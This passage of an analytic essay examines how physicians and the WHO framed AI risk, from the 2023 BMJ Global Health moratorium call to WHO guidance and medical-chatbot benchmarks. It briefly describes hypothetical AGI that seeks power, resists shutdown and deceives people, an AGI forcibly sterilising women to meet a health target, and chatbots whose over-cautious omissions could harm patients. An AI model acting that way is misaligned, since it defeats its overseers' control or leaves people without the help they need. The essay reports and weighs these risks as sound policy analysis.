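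The paper's evidence about narrow AI doesn't support its argument about AGI. Whether a campaign manipulated Kenyan voters, or whether unemployed people drink more, has no bearing on whether a machine would develop its own purposes. A reader could be convinced by everything in the paper about surveillance, weapons and jobs and still reject its argument about AGI, or the reverse.

Two other connections are looser. First, narrow AI could supply the means for a later disaster, since a hostile AGI would be more dangerous in a world full of autonomous weapons and automated infrastructure. Second, if governments have failed to control existing surveillance and weapons, they may well fail with something more powerful. McCoy argued along these lines when he told reporters that present social, political and legal conditions were not reducing the risk of catastrophe enough. This is a reasonable argument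 for having regulation in place before AGI arrives, but it assumes that AGI would be dangerous, so it can't prove that.

The gap also matters for policy. A moratorium on self-improving AGI, the paper's most dramatic demand, would not stop camera surveillance, drone manufacturing or the automation of jobs with narrow AI. It would therefore do almost nothing about the harms for which the paper has the most evidence.

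### The demands and the precaution they need

*Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* also calls for effective regulation of AI and a ban on certain types and uses of it. The moratorium would apply until that regulation was in place. The paper calls for international agreement to avoid an arms race, decisions free of conflicts of interest and lobbying, and more transparency from the military and the companies that develop AI. It asks health professionals for "evidence-based advocacy for safe AI, rooted in the precautionary principle". It cites IPPNW and its Nobel Prize as proof that the health community can change opinion about existential threats, in a passage quoted by Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*.

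The weak version of the precautionary principle is enough to justify regulation and transparency. The case for banning autonomous weapons hardly depends on the principle, because no one doubts that a weapon can kill. The dispute is about whether a ban would be fair, enforceable and militarily acceptable. Governments at the United Nations in 2021 had agreed only to keep talking, SBS News reported.

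Like moratoriums generally, this one needs the strong version of the precautionary principle, but its condition for restarting development is milder. Read literally, it would let developers resume once governments had passed effective regulation, and developers would have to prove that AGI was safe only if the new rules required it. The pause letter was stricter, as its signatories wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". How precautionary the doctors' moratorium is depends on what they would accept as effective regulation, which could reasonably mean anything from an accident register to a system like the one for new medicines.

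It is also hard to tell what the moratorium would have covered in 2023. The pause letter set a rough threshold, GPT-4, and a minimum length of six months. The doctors set no time limit, and they wanted to halt the development of self-improving AGI, which didn't exist yet. A regulator would have had to decide which existing projects counted. GPT-4 was not a self-improving AGI, but OpenAI was openly working towards AGI, so the moratorium might have stopped the training of its next model or might have allowed it as another narrow system.

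This uncertainty makes it harder to answer the objection that delaying AI could also delay medical advances that would save lives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had not signed the pause letter, said in the same week that advancing AI offered "tremendous benefits" in medicine and health. If he was right, a public health argument has to count the people who could die because of a delay. The doctors could reply that their moratorium would not cover the narrow systems that read scans or help to find drugs, but that reply works only if the useful systems are narrow.

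The paper's analysis is useful mainly for its breadth. It treats AI's effects on elections, weapons and unemployment together as threats to health, at a time when most medical writers were asking whether AI could diagnose patients. Its scenarios are not findings, even though the paper was peer reviewed, and it can't establish how likely the worst of them are. Its case for regulating narrow AI is fairly strong despite the gaps in the evidence, because regulation can be adjusted if the harms turn out to be smaller than expected. Its case for the moratorium rests mostly on arguments that AI researchers had already made.

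### What the newspapers reported

Many journalists reported a wider demand than the one in the paper. The confusion started with the publisher, BMJ Group, whose press release had a "halt to AI R&D" in its headline and a moratorium on "AI research" in its first sentence. HealthITAnalytics reported a call to halt AI research and mentioned the moratorium on AGI only at the end. SBS News wrote that the doctors had joined calls to suspend the development of AI. Both outlets probably took their wording from the press release. The Daily Mail also wrote of halting AI in general.

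Other outlets correctly reported that the proposed halt applied only to AGI. The Guardian's story, which The Irish Times ran as *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), included this limit in its first sentence. Becker's Hospital Review and Hacker, both writing for people who work in health care, also reported it accurately.

McCoy may have added to the confusion. Advisory Board quotes him as saying that it was "far from clear" that AI's benefits outweighed its harms in medicine and care, and then, after an omission, that "a moratorium is needed". The quotation doesn't limit the moratorium to AGI, so a hospital manager could easily have concluded that he wanted to stop medical AI.

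Press coverage broadened the use of "existential" in the same way. In their abstract, the authors apply the word to self-improving AGI. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) opens by applying it to AI as a whole and comparing AI to nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The authors did mention the campaign against nuclear weapons, but in the passage Becker's quotes, they use it to show what organised doctors can achieve, not to measure how dangerous AI is. The Daily Mail went furthest, presenting surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses, which the authors had described as threats to health, as three ways in which AI "could wipe out humans".

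Reporters also disagreed about what kind of document it was. The Irish Times called it an "open letter" in its headline, KFF Health News called it a "letter" in *Doctors, Experts Say AI Is Threat To Humanity, Should Be Regulated*, and Hacker called it a "major report". SBS News and Common Dreams called it a "study", the most misleading label because it suggests that the paper reported measurements. Axios and SBS News also mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, and treated the doctors as one more group taking up a warning that computer scientists had raised.

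Hacker's article is the exception, with a headline about inequality and harm to patients and no mention of AGI until later. It drew on the same paper as the Axios article, but people who read only one would have had a very different idea of what worried the doctors from people who read only the other.

### Criticism and later use

Critics of the extinction argument had long complained that it drew attention away from present harms. A post on an ethics blog run by the BMJ put the complaint sarcastically: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" The objection fits much of the press coverage better than it fits the paper, which discusses bias, misinformation and unemployment before it reaches AGI. The section on human extinction gave editors a headline, though most of the paper's evidence concerned other subjects.

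Some health researchers took up the subject. A week after the paper appeared, the WHO also called for caution, but about AI in health care. Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, cited existential risk as a reason for the global health community to get involved in AI. He recommended collaboration across disciplines, better governance and attention to equity, so that AI would reduce health inequalities. His recommendations were closer to guiding the technology than to stopping it. James Muller, a co-founder of IPPNW, later warned an assembly of Nobel laureates about the "fusion of AI with nuclear weapons", a danger that would exist even if no one built AGI.

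Two years after the paper, the wide coverage had apparently not led to much discussion of AGI among doctors. In *Artificial general intelligence*, a May 2025 article for British general practitioners, Armitage wrote that health professionals had paid the threat "almost no regard". He wanted them to take up the issue, so he had a reason to stress how neglected it was. But as one of the few doctors writing about it, he would also have been more likely than most to notice if others had started.

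## How the WHO and medical commissions applied caution to AI in health care

Armitage's complaint of neglect was about AGI, but health institutions had been urging caution about AI more generally since at least 2021. The WHO went further than the doctors in *BMJ Global Health* by asking for proof that AI helps patients. Nearly all of the institutions' advice, however, concerned the AI that hospitals, doctors and patients use.

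### The 2021 commission

In October 2019 a commission named after *The Lancet* and the *Financial Times* began to study how AI and other digital technologies would affect health, especially that of people aged 25 and under. Its members included Soumya Swaminathan of the WHO and an official from the European Commission. *The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030* (Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues, 2021) called for a "precautionary, mission-oriented, and value-based approach" to governing these technologies because large gaps remained in the evidence. It presented precaution as "established public health practice".

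The commissioners relied on a weak version of the precautionary principle, which was enough to support all their recommendations. Researchers disagreed about how digital technology affects people's health, and much of the evidence on its social effects came from social scientists, not medical researchers. The commissioners refused to postpone their analysis until better data arrived. They wanted health professionals and governments to treat digital technology as a determinant of health, governments to regulate powerful companies and protect patients' rights, and everyone to share health data on fairer terms. They also called for more investment in digital health care.

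The commission's report, by Kickbusch and colleagues, described surveillance, misinformation and the concentration of power as health issues eighteen months before the 2023 paper by Federspiel and colleagues. But its executive summary does not mention autonomous weapons or AGI.

### Six principles

The WHO held its first meeting on the ethics of AI and big data in Miami in 2017. In June 2021, after 18 months of drafting with 20 outside experts, it issued guidance on AI for health. By then other bodies had already produced at least 36 sets of principles for AI, according to *Global health and big data* (Goodman, Litewka and colleagues, 2023). The paper, some of whose authors worked on the guidance, describes the WHO's principles as the first international set written specifically for health.

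The WHO's six principles are that AI should respect people's autonomy, serve their safety and well-being, be open enough for users to understand, leave somebody accountable for mistakes, treat different groups fairly, and be sustainable. Few people would object to these, but the WHO's explanatory notes are more demanding. To respect autonomy, humans should stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. To protect safety and well-being, nobody should use AI that causes harm if another method would avoid that harm.

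Goodman and colleagues write that the experts' first practical question was whether to use AI at all. They avoided both "eager promotion and hyperbolic caution" and answered that health systems could use it if it was safe, unbiased and transparent, and if someone kept evaluating it after its introduction.

The guidance quickly became outdated. The WHO later admitted that in 2021 it had seen no evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would be widely available so soon.

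### The statement of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a week after Federspiel and colleagues published their paper, the WHO (2023) called for caution in using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, for health. It said it was enthusiastic about appropriate uses of the technology, but that people weren't taking the care they would normally take with anything new. It worried about biased training data, answers that sound authoritative but contain serious errors, the use of personal data without consent, and convincing health disinformation.

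The WHO warned against the "precipitous adoption of untested systems". It proposed measuring "clear evidence of benefit" before AI models came into widespread use in routine care. This is a demanding test, since even a harmless chatbot would fail it if it had no benefit. But the proposal restricts only widespread routine use, so a hospital could still run a trial and a company could still train a model of any size.

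Federspiel and colleagues had asked for nearly the reverse. They wanted a halt to the development of one kind of AI and did not require proof of benefit before it resumed. The two texts appeared so close together that readers could easily take them for one medical warning about AI, but a government could have followed the recommendations in either without carrying out any of those in the other.

The WHO's caution was partly meant to protect the future of medical AI, a motive that campaigners against asbestos and nuclear weapons never had. It argued that mistakes by untested systems could "erode trust in AI" and so delay the technology's long-term benefits.

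### What the 2024 guidance asks for

On 18 January 2024, the WHO published its full response, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which deals with large multimodal models. These models can take in several kinds of data, such as text and X-ray images, and produce several kinds of output. The document makes more than 40 recommendations, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. Governments do not have to follow them.

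The WHO assigns duties at each stage of an AI product's development and use. A developer, usually a large technology company, trains a general-purpose model. A provider adapts it into a product, such as a tool that drafts a doctor's notes. A deployer, such as a hospital or a health ministry, uses the product. The WHO says developers should disclose their training data, involve patients and health workers in the design, and pay a living wage to the people who label data and filter out violent material. Deployers should keep the models out of unsuitable settings and warn users about known errors. Governments should write and enforce rules at every stage.

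Some of the largest companies had been lobbying European officials to regulate only the finished products, not the underlying models. The WHO opposed this because a hospital that had no part in building a model may not understand its weaknesses, and only the developer can decide what data goes into it.

The WHO wants a regulator, such as the agency that already assesses medical devices, to evaluate and approve these models before anyone uses them in health care. In the recommendation closest to the Wingspread statement, developers and providers would "bear the burden of proof" that a product meets the legal minimum. Regulators should not assume that it is safe, or that it works better than methods already in wide use. How precautionary this is depends on where a government sets the minimum, which the WHO leaves to national law.

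Another recommendation, modeled on clinical trial registration, is that governments consider requiring developers to register medical algorithms at an early stage, or rewarding them for doing so. Registration would make it harder for a company to test ten systems and publish results for only the two that did well, making doctors think the technology is better than it is.

The WHO also wants to make it easier for injured patients to get compensation. Patients may be unable to show what happened inside a model, so governments could introduce a "presumption of causality", which would spare them from having to prove the whole chain of cause and effect. Governments could go further and make companies strictly liable, even if they had not been careless. The WHO acknowledges that strict liability might discourage the use of more sophisticated models, and suggests compensation funds that pay out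 without proof of fault.

Much of this matches the four components that Kriebel and colleagues drew from Wingspread. The WHO recommends acting before the evidence is complete, and it puts the burden of proof on the companies. It tells health ministries not to favour these models over proven treatments that lack funding, which is a way of considering alternatives. For participation, it suggests "human oversight colleges", through which patients could help shape models meant for them. Adam (2024) reported in *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns* that the WHO also recommends that independent auditors examine models in large-scale use after release and publish their findings.

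The evidence behind the guidance was mixed. In one study the WHO cites, evaluators compared chatbot and doctor answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum and preferred the chatbot's nearly 80% of the time. In another, models asked to summarise a simple set of facts invented something in 3% to 27% of cases. The systems in these studies are now several generations old, so a hospital can't infer much about a current model from either result. This supports the WHO's request for repeated audits, since a hospital can't rely on tests of one version to assess the next.

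### The record to 2026

Governments adopted AI much faster than they adopted the WHO's advice. WHO/Europe, the regional office that published the 2004 book on precaution, surveyed its 53 members, and 50 answered. It warned that AI was spreading through health care without basic legal protection for patients and staff. Digital Watch's *WHO/Europe warns safeguards lag as AI use grows in health care* reports that 32 countries used AI to help with diagnosis, half used chatbots for patients, four had a national strategy for AI in health, and seven more were writing one.

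Hans Kluge, who directs the regional office, repeated the figures in Lisbon in July 2026 in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (Kluge, 2026). He added that only one country in five taught health professionals about AI before they qualified, and that almost 40% had no ethical guidance on its use in health.

The contrast between 64% and 8% somewhat exaggerates the lack of control. The 8% are countries with a strategy specifically for AI in health, and a country without one may still have laws on medical devices and personal data. Software that helps to read scans is also an older technology than the language models in the WHO's 2023 statement. Chatbots, which half of the countries had introduced, are closer to what worried the WHO. The survey figures don't show how many of those countries had first measured any benefit.

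The regional office has responded mostly by building up expertise. WHO/Europe (2025) chose ten advisers on AI from 330 applicants. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* reports that it also ran a five-week online discussion, in which people from 105 countries concluded that the main obstacle to responsible AI was weak governing institutions rather than the technology. Someone who fears AGI could agree that these institutions are weak but would probably not accept that the technology is a lesser obstacle.

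In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, had an agenda item on harmonising rules and standards for data, digital health and AI. The World Health Professions Alliance contributed to that debate on behalf of the world federations of doctors, nurses, pharmacists, dentists and physiotherapists, which together claim to represent 47 million people. In its *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026), the alliance wanted AI to support health professionals without replacing them, licensed professionals to keep "final clinical authority", and developers to check for bias before deployment. Ten years earlier the doctors' and nurses' federations had joined IPPNW in calling nuclear weapons an existential danger, whereas on AI they were defending good care and, reasonably, their members' place in it.

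The same Assembly adopted a resolution on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale. According to WHO's *79th World Health Assembly adopts resolution to strengthen pharmacovigilance* (2026), the resolution encourages countries to use "digital tools and real world data" to find safety problems. The announcement does not mention AI. If AI is covered, it is as one of these tools for monitoring drugs. The resolution also covers the safety of "other health technologies", which could include medical software, but the announcement does not indicate that delegates had software in mind.

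On 21 September 2026 the WHO (2026) published a report on the ethics review of health research that involves AI, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. Ethics committees normally examine a study before it begins, a form of precaution that medicine has used for decades. However, this kind of review covers only health research, so a company training a general-purpose model would not normally have to submit its plans to a hospital's ethics committee.

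### Extinction, AGI and loss of control

Neither the WHO's statement of May 2023 nor Kluge's Lisbon speech mentioned any of these. The harms he named were wrong diagnoses, health workers misled by systems they cannot question, and the loss of public trust. The title of his speech uses the word "irreversible" to describe the gap between using AI and governing it, whereas governments used the word in the Rio Declaration for environmental damage.

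In its 2024 guidance, the WHO wrote that the output of large models is "not always predictable or controlled", although its example was a conversation that makes a user uncomfortable. A section on "dangerous" algorithms uses the word for models that gradually replace people as the source of knowledge. The WHO feared that people would trust fluent answers from systems with no moral reasoning, that false information would fill the internet, and that later models trained on it would get worse. It warned that humans could then lose control over the production of knowledge, including in "systems on which societies depend".

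The WHO's concern is a serious loss of control that occurs when people trust a machine too readily. In the scenario of Federspiel and colleagues, by contrast, the machine develops its own goals. To address misplaced trust, the WHO wants machine-written text to be labelled and humans to take part in decisions.

In its guidance, the WHO suggested that governments require general-purpose models to be predictable, interpretable, secure and "corrigible", a term AI safety researchers use for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The WHO did not define the word in its recommendation or mention switching anything off, so it may only have meant that developers should be able to fix errors.

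The WHO mentioned a moratorium in a single sentence, as "an early suggestion for addressing concern" about these models. It observed that most governments now preferred to steer AI towards socially useful ends, but gave no argument against a moratorium. It did not mention extinction or AGI in its chapters on the risks of these models, although it discussed a Belgian's suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, an investment bank's forecast that 300 million jobs would disappear or get worse, and the water that data centres consume.

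### Why the WHO kept to health care

The WHO's legal mandate partly explains why it has not connected AGI with health. After the 1996 court ruling on nuclear weapons, it had good reason to avoid telling governments which technologies they may build. But the ruling left it free to study health effects, including those of an AI disaster. In 2024 the WHO also commented on matters outside medicine, such as the pay of data workers and technology companies' hold over academic research. It justified its interest in AI's energy use by estimating that climate change would cause 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, some of them from malaria. It could make a similar case for studying how AGI might affect health.

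A second possible reason is that medicine expects measurements, and nobody has measured a catastrophe caused by AGI. However, the WHO did not apply that standard to everything it discussed. Its warning that doctors might lose the ability to make moral judgements was a forecast, as was its fear about human knowledge. It was willing to speculate about harms that would grow out of things people could already see chatbots doing. In early 2024 it still considered it unproven that these models could perform a wide range of tasks. An organisation with that doubt was unlikely to write about AGI, though the doubt has since become harder to justify.

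What member states want probably matters more. Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over ‘Data Sovereignty’* reports a debate at the WHO's Executive Board before the 2026 Assembly. The European Union wanted the WHO to lead work on common rules. Israel proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under supervision. Cameroon, speaking for the African states, feared that foreign companies would collect Africans' health data, train AI on it and sell the results back to them. Barbados wanted countries to treat such data as a national asset. These governments disagreed about who should profit from medical AI and who should write the rules, but none, in this account, argued for slowing it down. The WHO said in 2024 that several governments were in an "arms race" for technological supremacy, so they have little reason to ask a health agency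 to stop it.

The WHO also hopes that AI will help people who have no doctor. It expects the world to be short of 10 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries, and thinks that models "proven to be safe and effective" might make up some of the shortfall. Its page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* describes the goal as helping member states "take AI to the people". Using AI this way calls for caution because developers train most models on data from rich countries. A patient in a village without a clinic is more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to have anyone who can correct it. According to Adam, Alain Labrique, the WHO's director for digital health, told reporters in 2024 that spreading existing inequities was "the very last thing" he wanted.

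The WHO was writing about general-purpose models, which it hoped would one day advise patients and assist with diagnosis. These hopes make a moratorium unattractive, though they do not reduce the danger of AGI. Halting the development of more capable models might also have delayed the help the WHO wanted for poor countries.

None of these explanations is based on a WHO statement about why it left extinction out. The most persuasive is that no group of member states pushed for its inclusion. The WHO resumed its work on nuclear war only after three small island states pressed for it. WHO staff are drafting a digital health strategy for 2028 to 2033, which will go to the Executive Board in January 2027. A government that wanted the WHO to study the health consequences of losing control of AI could ask for this as part of that strategy.

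## How the harm-spectrum approach differs from the extinction-risk approach

Some health writers take a harm-spectrum approach, treating AI harms, from wrong diagnoses and biased software to extinction, as one range of threats to health. The WHO, by contrast, left extinction out of its advice on AI. People who take the extinction-risk approach start from the worst outcome, the death of everyone, and ask how likely it is and what would prevent it. Their best-known text is a single-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023, three weeks after the paper by Federspiel and colleagues. The statement calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Brave (in a) new world* (Erren, Lewis and Shaw, 2023), more than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers signed it.

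Supporters of the two approaches may ask for the same law, but they would still disagree about whom to blame, and different evidence would change each side's mind.

### Victims and culprits

Faerron Guzmán describes almost the whole range of harms in one short article. He starts with algorithms that misdiagnose patients or deny insurance cover to members of racial minorities, then moves on to false information about vaccines and dangerous germs created with AI, on purpose or by accident. At the far end, an AI whose goals conflict with people's could disrupt supply chains and essential utilities, or threaten human existence.

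He is concerned throughout with who suffers most. He expects companies to sell the benefits of AI to rich countries first, while minorities and people in poor countries are harmed by the errors of systems trained on biased data. He cites HIV as a precedent, since it devastated countries that could not get the medicines. On this view, a technology that improves average health can still do harm by widening the gap between rich and poor.

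Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so people who study it usually speak of protecting humanity as a whole. Some scholars object that speaking of a single "humanity" can hide how a few rich countries produce nuclear weapons and advanced AI while every country bears the risk. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews this argument.

Health writers often blame powerful organisations. In a conclusion reprinted by BMJ Group (2023), Federspiel and colleagues name the "military–corporate industrial complex" and the social media companies that spread targeted misinformation, and want to "dilute power". In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) would start an ethical critique of AI with the power of the largest technology companies. People who fear extinction tend to see the danger in the unsolved technical problem of giving a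 very capable machine goals that match human values. They also worry about the race to build such a machine, but Armitage writes that "humanity is currently racing" towards AGI, which spreads the blame widely.

This difference affects whom each side will work with. AI executives could sign the extinction statement because it contains no accusation against them, but they would have found it much harder to sign a call to reduce their own power.

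### Measuring errors in medical advice

Researchers can measure the harms at the everyday end of the spectrum. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tests how much harm language models could do when they advise doctors. The team chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They altered details to hide the patients' identities, and made 1,000 variants, with changes that should not affect the right advice, to see whether the models stayed consistent.

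To determine what good advice would be, the team then asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate actions in each case, and merged the suggestions into 4,249 options, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians independently rated whether each option would do more good than harm, and how badly a patient might suffer if a doctor did the wrong thing or failed to do the right one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

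The team tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

No patient received this advice, so the study measures potential harm. Nobody can turn 24.6% into a number of injured people without knowing how often doctors follow such advice unchanged. The grading software also often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. Developers have since released stronger models, so the percentages will soon be out of date, but other researchers can repeat the test.

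In a second part of the study, 101 American generalist physicians did better on cases when they had help from AI than when they used conventional resources. But they often left out good suggestions from the AI, and they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

Members of the public, who lack medical training, face a similar problem. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the largest study of people using language models to help make medical decisions. The study found that inaccurate and inconsistent information put people at risk.

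Evidence like this can reassure people as well as alarm them. If almost none of the answers in *First, do NOHARM* had been dangerous, doctors would have had less reason to worry. Developers can also use the results to decide what to fix. Most of the severe errors were omissions, so developers can look for ways to make the answers more complete.

### Estimating the chance of extinction

Armitage separately lists harms from current AI, one of which is that a chatbot might agree with a patient's plan to stop taking antipsychotic drugs. For AGI, he borrows two categories from AI safety research. Misuse is when people deliberately use AGI to cause harm, and misalignment is when AGI pursues goals, or ways of reaching them, that conflict with human values.

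He then describes how each threat would harm public health. A cyberattack that alters medical records endangers patients, disinformation leads people to refuse vaccines, and help with biological weapons could cause mass casualties. In one of his examples of misalignment, an AGI told to improve maternal health might forcibly sterilise women to prevent deaths in childbirth.

Translating AI risks into health terms works well for misuse, but much less well for loss of control, where Armitage's column of health impacts lists an AGI that seeks power, resists shutdown and deceives people. These are machine behaviours, not illnesses or injuries. For extinction, the health impact is that everyone dies. Calling this a health threat may persuade doctors that it is their concern, but adds no evidence that extinction will happen. For that, Armitage relies on AI researchers' arguments and forecasts. He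 uses the language of health but largely follows the extinction-risk approach.

Those forecasts have less data behind them than estimates of the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and put the chance that one hits Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that nobody can do the same for most threats that people create, because some of the events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some would involve several dangers that make one another worse. Researchers therefore ask experts for their judgement.

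Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of one from misaligned AI at about one in ten over the next century, though he intends his estimates to give the right order of magnitude, not precise figures. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%, according to Torres. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. Because the answers vary with the wording, they are less stable than a measurement, but they still show that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously.

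### Multiplying probability by harm

One way to compare a common harm with an unlikely disaster is to calculate expected harm. You multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A 10% chance of 50 deaths and a 90% chance of none gives an expected harm of five deaths.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion people use AI each year and that it severely harms 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100,000 people a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people within a century. That is 80 million expected deaths, or an average of 800,000 a year. If the chance is only 0.01%, the average falls to 8,000 a year, and the everyday harm affects more than twelve times as many people.

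The two are equal when the chance of extinction is 0.125%, or 1 in 800. In the last column below, extinction counts as the loss of a trillion lives, most of them in the future.

| Invented case | Average per year, counting 8 billion lives | Average per year, counting a trillion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm to 1 in 10,000 of a billion users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% chance of extinction within a century | 800,000 | 100 million |
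| 0.125% chance | 100,000 | 12.5 million |
| 0.01% chance | 8,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% chance | 800 | 100,000 |

The calculation treats a severe harm as equivalent to a death. If one in ten of the severely harmed users died and only deaths were counted, the two risks would be equal at 0.0125% instead. The yearly average of 800,000 deaths also doesn't describe any actual year, because a 1% chance of extinction means a 99% chance that nobody dies this way.

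The example shows that concern about extinction doesn't depend on counting future generations. Ord's estimate of one in ten, if taken as the chance of extinction, would mean an average of 8 million deaths a year among people alive now. Someone who accepts an estimate anywhere near that will think extinction matters more than the invented everyday harm, but someone who puts the chance well below 1 in 800 will think so only if they also count people who haven't been born.

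Counting future people changes the result. With a trillion lives at stake, the two harms are equal when the probability of extinction is only 1 in 100,000. Experts surveyed could not reliably distinguish such a small chance from zero, yet the comparison would depend on it. Longtermism, a philosophy that places a high moral value on future generations, supports this kind of counting. Jecker and colleagues agree that future people count, but reply that "ethics is about more than doing the math", and want to ensure first that people now living can have minimally good lives. There is also disagreement, which arithmetic can't settle, about whether never being born harms people.

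Someone who accepts the 1% figure need not spend every dollar on preventing extinction, because a policy's value depends on how much harm it removes. Suppose one policy halves the everyday harm, sparing 50,000 people a year, while another cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. Counting only people alive now, the second saves an average of 8,000 lives a year. The first does more good, even though extinction is the larger risk.

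### Acting without a probability

Precaution is meant for cases in which nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station* divides the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. A regulator who follows the principle asks whether a disaster is plausible and whether anyone could reverse it, and doesn't need to decide whether its probability is 1% or 0.01%.

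*Science for Pandemic Preparedness* recounts how, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO waited for sufficient evidence that the new virus passed from person to person. An independent panel later concluded that the WHO could have told countries to assume this from the beginning. The panel did not need to put a percentage on the risk, because people already knew how similar respiratory viruses behaved. AGI has no comparable precedent, so the grounds for concern have to come from theory and from the behaviour of less capable systems.

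The same article points out that doctors usually demand more evidence for giving a treatment than for doing nothing. That makes sense when a drug might injure the patient, but in public health doing nothing may be just as dangerous as acting. When critics of masks said during the pandemic that there was little evidence masks worked, a precautionary official could have asked them for evidence that masks didn't work.

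For the worst disasters, some people propose a stricter rule called maximin, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. An article in Lawfare argues for using it in AI regulation if the chance of catastrophe is more than trivial. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein calls the rule tempting when people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

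The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, finds the worst outcome unacceptable, and cares little about the gains that caution gives up. Choices about AGI may meet the first two conditions, but a patient with an incurable disease cares a great deal about the gains. Maximin is therefore harder to accept for AI than for a technology that offers only small benefits.

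Price (2024) proposes in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This rule falls between expected harm and precaution. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

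For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit based on the safety record of airlines, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The comparison is loose because airlines still have a few serious accidents a year, and humanity couldn't recover from extinction. His rule is more convincing as a reason to investigate a possible catastrophe instead of dismissing it. It doesn't settle whether people should fund research, inspect companies or stop development.

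### Precaution against precaution

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. For example, allowing AGI may lead to a catastrophe and forbidding it may block a cure for a fatal disease, so a government that had to avoid both risks could neither allow AGI nor forbid it.

He thinks people don't notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so they may be angrier about a patient a new machine injures than about one it could have saved. They also focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and they underestimate the side effects of regulation.

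Medical chatbots are a small example of how caution can cause harm. A model that refuses to answer a difficult question avoids giving bad advice, but the patient may need the answer. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions. GPT-5.2, one of the two models it ranked as most safety-trained, averaged 0.09 for advice and 1.13 for omissions. The other, Opus, averaged 0.16 and 0.79. But Llama 4 had by far the worst omission score, 2.28, so less safety training would not necessarily make models more forthcoming. Opus also did the scoring, which is a reason to be careful with its good result.

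*Science for Pandemic Preparedness* answers Sunstein's objection with the case of DDT, a pesticide that damages ecosystems but also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Critics say that precaution would lead to a ban on DDT and therefore to more malaria. The paper replies that these critics wrongly assume there are only two options, and that precaution would not automatically lead to a ban. Officials would examine all the benefits and risks, look for other ways to control malaria, and consult the people who live with the disease.

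This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but it means officials can no longer rely on the principle alone to decide. When they examine the benefits and risks of every option, they are doing much of what Sunstein wants. For AI, they would have to consider options between a complete halt and no rules at all, and judge roughly how much danger each would remove. This doesn't undermine the weak version of the principle, which is only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction.

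### Patients who have to wait

If AI can save lives, every year of delay may lead to deaths it could have prevented. *First, do NOHARM* gives this objection some support. The researchers scored a "Do Nothing" control, in which the patient received none of the recommended care, and it had more potential for harm than any of the language models. They urge critics of medical AI to ask "compared with what?", because many patients can't easily see a specialist.

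Comparing AI with this control exaggerates its benefit, since most patients without AI still have a doctor. The trial with 101 physicians is a fairer comparison, and AI helped there too. These results are a good reason not to remove today's tools from clinics. They are less relevant to a moratorium on AGI, which could leave those tools in use.

Supporters of a moratorium should still admit that it might lead to deaths. In another invented example, a two-year halt delays advances that would have saved 500,000 people a year, so a million people die. If we count only people alive now, the halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 to save as many lives on average. That might be easy if researchers used the two years to learn how to control AGI. If they learned nothing and development then resumed as before, a million people would have died for little more than a delay.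 The case for a halt therefore depends on what people would do during it, which we can't determine from precaution or a survey of experts.

### Attention and distraction

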